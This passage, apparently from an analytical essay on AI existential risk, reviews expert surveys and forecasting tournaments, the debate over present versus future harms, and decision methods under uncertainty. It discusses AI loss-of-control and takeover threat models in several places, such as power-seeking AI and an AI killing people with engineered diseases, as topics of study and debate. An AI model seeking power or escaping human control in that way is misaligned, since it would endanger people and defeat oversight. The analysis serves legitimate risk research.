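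Müller and Spielkamp explain that a company might find this warning convenient because its profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI kills everyone. The company therefore loses nothing by talking about extinction, but it can lose a lot by taking precautions. One way to judge its sincerity is to see whether it accepts precautions that cost it money. The early record favored the critics, since no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023, but the heads of three signed the statement on extinction two months later.

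The Distraction Argument can be useful to companies too. Nick Clegg made it while he was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which was developing its own powerful models and had an interest in avoiding new restrictions on them. Anyone who rejects the warnings because Altman benefits from them should, by the same reasoning, reject Clegg's reply.

### What writers on rogue AI leave unsaid

Whoever benefits, the case for catastrophe depends on its premises, and many writers leave theirs unstated. Bareis and colleagues collected the 81 papers in their review by searching two large databases of academic journals in September 2024. Besides the claims about machine consciousness, they found several habits:

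- Many papers treat people and machines as rivals in a contest, and infer general ability from success at a game or an exam.
- Many move from AI to AGI without explaining how one would become the other.
- Many calculate probabilities for unprecedented events, which makes a guess look like a measurement.
- Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, money and political support that a dangerous system would need.

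The unforeseeable-risks argument does not depend on conscious machines or exact probabilities, so the objection that matters most to it is that it overlooks AI's material needs. Every large model runs in a data center, and the people who own that data center or supply its power could intervene. But a fuller account of money and politics would not always be reassuring, because competition also leads developers to cut corners.

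Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, thinks comparing AI with people does harm of its own. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he describes the people he meets at conferences on AI risk as well-meaning experts. He worries that if they keep announcing that superhuman AI is a few years away, others will trust today's unreliable systems with work those systems can't do. People may also blame "the model" for decisions that a company made. He offers his own experience and no measurements, but the effects he describes would be harmful even if the warnings distracted nobody.

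Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", a phrase the historian David Brock uses for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the actual ones. Their evidence doesn't establish this. Finding weak arguments in 81 papers shows only that those papers are badly argued, and much of the debate has taken place in books, blogs and preprints, which the two databases mostly exclude. Their claim that spending resources on one future "inevitably" takes them from another problem is also questionable, because the money or attention might come from something unrelated to AI, or the total might grow.

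### Measures that serve both concerns

Present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could worsen other existential risks. Müller and Spielkamp describe a possible chain of events in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation countries can't deal with a threat to everyone. They complain that longtermists neglect such chains because they are hard to model. This idea is close to what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

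Some rules would help with both present harms and future catastrophe. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price recommended a "joined-up approach" because regulators will have to handle both kinds of risk anyway.

Transparency is the clearest example of a measure that would help with both present harms and future catastrophe. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who called the rogue-machine scenario a fantasy in Scientific American in 2023, complained that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company wouldn't describe its training data. People who fear that scenario need the same information to tell whether a model has learned something new or is repeating its training data. Independent testers with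 access to a model could check it for both racial bias and hacking ability.

Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, suits unforeseen dangers particularly well. A ban on a list of harmful outputs covers only what lawmakers thought of, but a company that must pay for any serious harm has a reason to look for other dangers. This applies to both a biased hiring tool and a model that breaks into a hospital's network. Liability would not work for an existential catastrophe because nobody would be left to sue, so people who fear one also want restrictions that apply before any harm occurs.

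Concerns about future catastrophe and present harms do sometimes compete. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased and abusive material from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Similarly, isolating a powerful model during testing does nothing for a job applicant rejected by a much simpler program. SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm, which many critics of present-day AI also want, but it applied only to the largest models. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous.

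Müller and Spielkamp doubt that people can settle such conflicts by compromise while one side holds that preventing extinction outweighs everything else. Their objection applies to anyone who gives present harms no weight compared with a possible catastrophe. It is weaker against someone who wants developers to isolate their tests and employers to check their hiring software, because different people would do the work and each company would pay for its own.

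## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is, and can their numbers be trusted?

How much people should spend to prevent a catastrophe depends partly on how likely it is. Researchers have been asking experts for estimates since well before ChatGPT, and the answers differ greatly. In one project, two groups worked on the question together. Afterward, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group made up mainly of skilled forecasters put it at 0.12%.

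### The survey of AI researchers

The most quoted estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey, run in October 2023, covered 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those contacted took part. The researchers kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people who worry about AI, and they found no sign of a large bias, though they couldn't rule one out.

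They asked 1,321 of the participants how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers.

Grace and colleagues gave two other groups slightly different versions of the question. When they added "within the next 100 years", the median stayed at 5%. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI, the median was 10%. It should not have been higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to imagine when the question names a definite cause.

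Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably harder to sway, but nobody knows by how much.

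So the 5% is a rough indication that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, including many optimists. In a separate question, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The survey's respondents also gave far more support to the first premise of the unforeseeable-risks argument than to the idea of hostile machines. About 69% thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people, and 82% expected such systems to find unexpected ways of achieving goals. Of the 11 traits listed, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not.

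Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event on existential risk at Harvard University, attendees' median answer to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, so they were not a random sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Perhaps learning about the dangers makes people worry, or perhaps only worried people learn about them.

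### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents may spend only a minute on a question about extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, wanted people to spend months on such questions. From June to October 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones.

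Nobody can wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so the organizers rewarded long-range forecasts by another method, called reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other participants would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
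|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI, so the experts' figures come from a small group.

Skeptics in the tournament doubted that an AI system would make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places, and expected humanity to defend itself. The other side answered that an AI system could use many methods, such as engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate changed hardly anyone's mind. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence for what they already believed,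 which is easier when nobody will be able to check a forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

People who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This supports the skeptics only if predicting other people's opinions is a good sign of predicting the future. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

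The two groups agreed more about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They may have thought that work on AI was underfunded.

The 20% and 0.12% estimates come from a later Forecasting Research Institute project, in which 22 people from the two camps looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

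### Newer panels

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts new questions to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, which asked about timing. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert put the midpoint of the likely dates at 2050. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost.

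The ninth round of forecasts, which ended on June 10, covered catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for two scenarios for AI progress. If AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 10%. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt.

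The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters rated this disaster as more likely than the experts did, so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk can't simply reflect a belief that AI is harmless.

A third project shows that estimates also depend on how "catastrophe" is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The definition makes this result less alarming than it sounds beside the LEAP forecasts. According to IDM's *AI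 Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so a wave of fraud about five times as large could count as catastrophic.

The definition of catastrophe doesn't fully explain these estimates. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% likely (1 − 0.9^18). The risks surely overlap, which lowers that figure, but the LEAP experts gave at most about a 25% chance by 2031 to an event with a similar financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. People asked about 24 dangers one at a time may not check what overall risk their answers imply.

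Journalists can blur the definition of catastrophe further. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. That single figure covers both a model that could help build a weapon and a weapon that has killed a million people, which are very different outcomes.

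### Checking the forecasts that have come due

No one can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the tournament's participants also made many short-range predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

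They also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and comprehension of long texts. Superforecasters had given the actual results on these tests and the olympiad an average probability of just under 10%, and experts about 25%.

General caution about technology doesn't seem to explain the forecasters' underestimates, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

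Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical member of either group didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

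Extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI doesn't help to estimate the risk of extinction. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that doing so would probably give a very low chance, but the forecast would apply to present systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

Later forecasts have gone wrong in the same direction. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Three years later AI systems had already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described, and proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, as Scott Aaronson reported. In late 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recounts, the median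 LEAP expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them.)

In April 2026 the panel also predicted how high METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, would be by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

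Not everyone has been too conservative. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group predicted most of the benchmark scores well. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, they predicted a score of 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a programming test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% actual).

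They did worse on what happened outside the tests. They predicted that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

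This group expected rapid progress and got the benchmarks roughly right, but its members who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Its success therefore doesn't show that worried people understand AI better. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so nobody can yet use the track record to decide between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

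### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will change the world slowly, argue that governments should ignore such estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of thousands of other drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and large industrial accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

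Another way to estimate the probability is to work it out from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth, how frequency falls with size, and roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, whose dangers depend on inventions nobody has made and on how governments and companies behave.

Even a good track record is almost no evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. They give identical answers to all other questions, and their scores barely differ even on the rare events. Showing which forecaster was better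 would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring methods can also heavily penalize forecasters who call an event impossible if it then happens, which gives those who are unsure a reason to give higher estimates.

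The argument about track records is very hard to answer. The argument about bias is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political view, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

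They also write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but their own argument doesn't support this. As one reader of the essay replied, the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little evidence behind the numbers but thinks expert judgment may still be the best evidence available. He wants analysts to use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside it.

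### The number implied by a decision

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. If money is all that matters, the measure is worth buying when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. In deciding whether to buy it, a government acts as if the chance is above or below that figure, even if no official writes down an estimate.

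Stating a probability at least lets others challenge it. A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that published probabilities let readers see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other less numerical methods.

But a decision shows at most whether someone's estimate is above or below a threshold, and sometimes not even that, because she may think the measure wouldn't work or would violate people's rights. Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all. And although a government must act on some judgment, that doesn't make the experts' median a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the whole reply and still object to an official who defends an expensive law by citing a survey.

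The threshold is useful because it shows when the disagreement matters. The $1 billion measure is worth taking whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%. If it cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and the measure would be worth taking at 20% but not at 1%.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked about thresholds for action in a 2026 survey on AI and national security. IST's *ai and the future of national security* reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also from IST, reports that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would push for action. If both figures refer to the same event, at least a fifth of respondents thought the chance was below 5% but still high enough to act on, without needing to settle whether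 it was 1% or 4%.

### From errors about progress to estimates of danger

A forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 should expect other abilities, including dangerous ones, to arrive sooner than she had thought. Her estimate of the risk of extinction may not have been too low by the same factor, because it also depends on what AI systems would do once they had those abilities.

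A follow-up survey to the tournament makes it possible to separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about danger. The superforecasters who took part had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had been completely wrong about timing, correcting the mistake would have raised their estimate only about fourfold, still below the experts' original 2%. Most of the disagreement is about how AGI would behave and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics medal provides little evidence about either.

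Forecasters who underestimate AI progress also underestimate its benefits. In LEAP's tenth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters thought rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Faster progress therefore increases both the danger of careless development and the benefits lost to delay.

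The tournament's written reasons may be more useful than its numbers for assessing the argument about unforeseeable risks. Participants who thought AI could kill everyone mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and tiny robots. A probability based on those possibilities leaves out dangers nobody thought of, and it is unclear how much to add for them. It also leaves out defenses that nobody has invented yet.

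The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the forecasters will have made another serious error about timing, but people will still disagree about what happens next.

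## How should one decide when the dangers cannot be listed?

Experts are unlikely to agree soon on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad measures and waiting may allow harm before any measures are in place. It arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess.

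The decision is easier when one of the two mistakes can be easily undone. The companies that added safeguards in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that a model would help make biological weapons, can remove them if they prove unnecessary. The decision is much harder when the precaution could itself do serious harm, such as a delay of years to a system that might cure diseases. It then depends on how much weight to give dangers that nobody has described.

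### Adding up an incomplete list

The usual way to make a risky decision is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose officials are deciding whether to allow the release of an AI model. They expect it to bring $10 billion in benefits. They can also think of one serious accident, which has a 1% chance of happening and would do $200 billion in damage. The accident reduces the expected value of the release by $2 billion, to $8 billion.

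Now suppose the officials suspect that they have missed something, and they give "anything else" a 1% chance. The release is still worthwhile only if the missing outcomes would do less than $800 billion in damage on average. Nobody can tell whether they would, because nobody knows what they are, and even the 1% is arbitrary. Carpenter and colleagues point out that probability theory assumes that people can describe the outcomes and tell them apart.

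Nuclear engineers face a milder version of this problem, since reactors rarely melt down. They divide the plant into pumps, valves and switches whose failure rates they know, then calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures should occur. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose using this method for AI, but acknowledge that nobody can easily divide a neural network this way. They therefore ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, and to leave an ample buffer for risks that nobody has thought of. The bands are a reasonable response to poor data, but the buffer is harder to get right because calculating its proper size would require knowing a good deal about the missing risks.

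Laws can have the same gap. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to identify the risks and estimate their likelihood. Fry (2025) objects in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI systems present uncertainties nobody can calculate. This is a fair criticism of that requirement, but the Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, which can help with dangers nobody listed.

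### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a statistical model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses this example to explain that a sensible person would be much less confident than that, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be a disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

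P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

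One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often safety arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. A safety argument can also fail because its theory is wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth's interior.

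Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before one opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

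Some physicists have been much more confident than that. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is that reliable, but several independent arguments can be much more reliable than one. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano's analysis had backup arguments of this kind. It gave reasons to think any black holes would evaporate, and further reasons to think they would be harmless if they didn't.

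The formula makes little difference to moderate estimates. If the risk from AI is 5% according to an argument, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%, the overall risk is only 5.5%. The formula also lowers estimates close to certainty. If someone has an argument that AI is 99% likely to kill everyone, but accepts a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and a 5% risk if it is, their overall estimate should be about 80%.

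The formula matters most when someone claims that a system poses almost no danger. Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, would have posed almost no danger to outsiders if the models had really had no internet access. Unlisted dangers belong in P(X|not A), the risk that remains if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it.

### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

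On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of about six megatons (Ord and colleagues give a range of four to eight), but the bomb released 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel. The designers knew it would contribute to the explosion, but they expected the rest, lithium-7, to do nothing. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the lithium-7 instead turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died.

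Physicists had already made a calculation with much higher stakes. In 1942 Edward Teller, then working on the atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon judged this extremely unlikely, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. A study written in 1946 concluded that however hot the air became, it would lose energy as radiation faster than it gained energy from fusion, so the reaction would die out. It also described further work as highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

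Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium and not about the nitrogen in the atmosphere. This was only partly luck, because the atmospheric study left a margin for error, while the forecast for Castle Bravo depended heavily on one assumption about lithium-7. But the bomb's designers were outstanding scientists who knew the stakes were high, and they still underestimated its yield by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who argues that an AI system is safe has no theory as reliable as nuclear physics to start from.

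### The precautionary principle

Environmental regulators had to deal with incomplete science long before AI developers did. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle, which applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much to do or how plausible a threat has to be.

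Strong forms of the precautionary principle, such as the one a group of scientists and campaigners set out in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it. It is hard to see how any developer could do that if nobody can list the dangers.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Delaying a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Refusing to build advanced AI could similarly lead to deaths that the AI would have prevented. Sunstein thinks people find the principle's advice clear only because they notice some risks and overlook others. A defender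 can reply that a new technology brings unfamiliar dangers, while people have already learned to live with the old ones. This may be a reason to give unfamiliar dangers extra weight, but the familiar ones still have to be counted.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version of the precautionary principle. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a mountain guide can take a long, safe path or a shortcut beneath a slope of loose snow. She has no idea how likely an avalanche is, but one would kill her whole party, and the shortcut would save only an hour. She should clearly take the long path. If one of her party were bleeding to death, however, that hour would matter a great deal, and the rule would no longer apply. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so the guide can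 ignore purely imaginary dangers.

With AI, the condition about small gains is the hardest to satisfy. A healthy 25-year-old may not mind waiting ten years for better medicine, but a cancer patient can't wait. The condition about realism is awkward for the unforeseeable-risks argument, because nobody can judge whether an outcome is realistic before thinking of it. Defenders can rightly reply that further surprises are realistic because AI has often surprised its developers, but this doesn't show that a catastrophic surprise is realistic.

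Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to take precautions against extinction from AI. Their argument combines the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, with the right to life, which they think requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

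Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal meaning. Its status is also uncertain. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law, and in 2011 an international tribunal saw only a "trend" toward making it part of customary law. Even if the duty exists, a state might fulfill it with fairly modest rules, because Druzin and colleagues base it on the weak form of the principle.

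In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and found that only four were. One was the US vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. Regulators have more often failed to act on real dangers in time, as with asbestos and leaded gasoline. The review came from an agency sympathetic to precaution, and others might classify some cases differently. It also covered only hazards that somebody had already named, so it is weak evidence about how to treat dangers not yet identified.

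### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined ones, and want to make the list of dangers longer. They warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. They propose "dark speculation", in which one group writes detailed stories about disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do.

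The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning, scattering radioactive cesium while a light wind blew to the northeast. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues describe a comparable scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway. Writing such a scenario turns an unimagined event into one that underwriters can price.

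An analyst who counts only observed events can underestimate expected losses. Suppose AI causes one kind of accident every two years, at a cost of $1 billion each time. The analyst expects losses of $0.5 billion a year. A colleague also includes an attack that has never happened, but which underwriters expect once in 50 years at a cost of $100 billion. This adds $2 billion a year, so her estimate is $2.5 billion, five times as high.

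Carpenter and colleagues give the first analyst's bias as (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where λ is how many times a year the imagined event happens, ξ is the average damage, and π is the chance that the analyst accounts for the event anyway. The bias is −$2 billion a year if π is zero and −$1.5 billion on average if π is 25%. Both analysts still leave out events that nobody has imagined. If those cost $3 billion a year, even the higher estimate would be less than half the true total. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who do the exercise may become overconfident about what remains.

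The exercise could also exaggerate the danger. Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be skeptical of a frightening story and give it a low probability. But nobody can check a price for a disaster that has never happened. In the mathematical model, the underwriters' errors cancel out on average only because Carpenter and colleagues assume they do. Vivid details can make a story seem more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely. And in the Delphi study, experts rated 24 AI risks one at a time, and their answers seemed to imply an implausibly high total.

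Even if the prices are wrong, the stories may be useful because they can show where someone could intervene. In the subway story, for instance, a suspicious request to the AI system could prompt security agencies to check laboratories for missing supplies.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, would rely less on listing dangers. They want developers to expose AI systems to small, recoverable failures so that the systems go beyond resilience and get better at handling surprises. They call catastrophic surprises inevitable in complex environments, but the theorem they cite shows only that mistaken beliefs could lead to one. Their method also depends on the failures staying small.

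### Pascal's mugging

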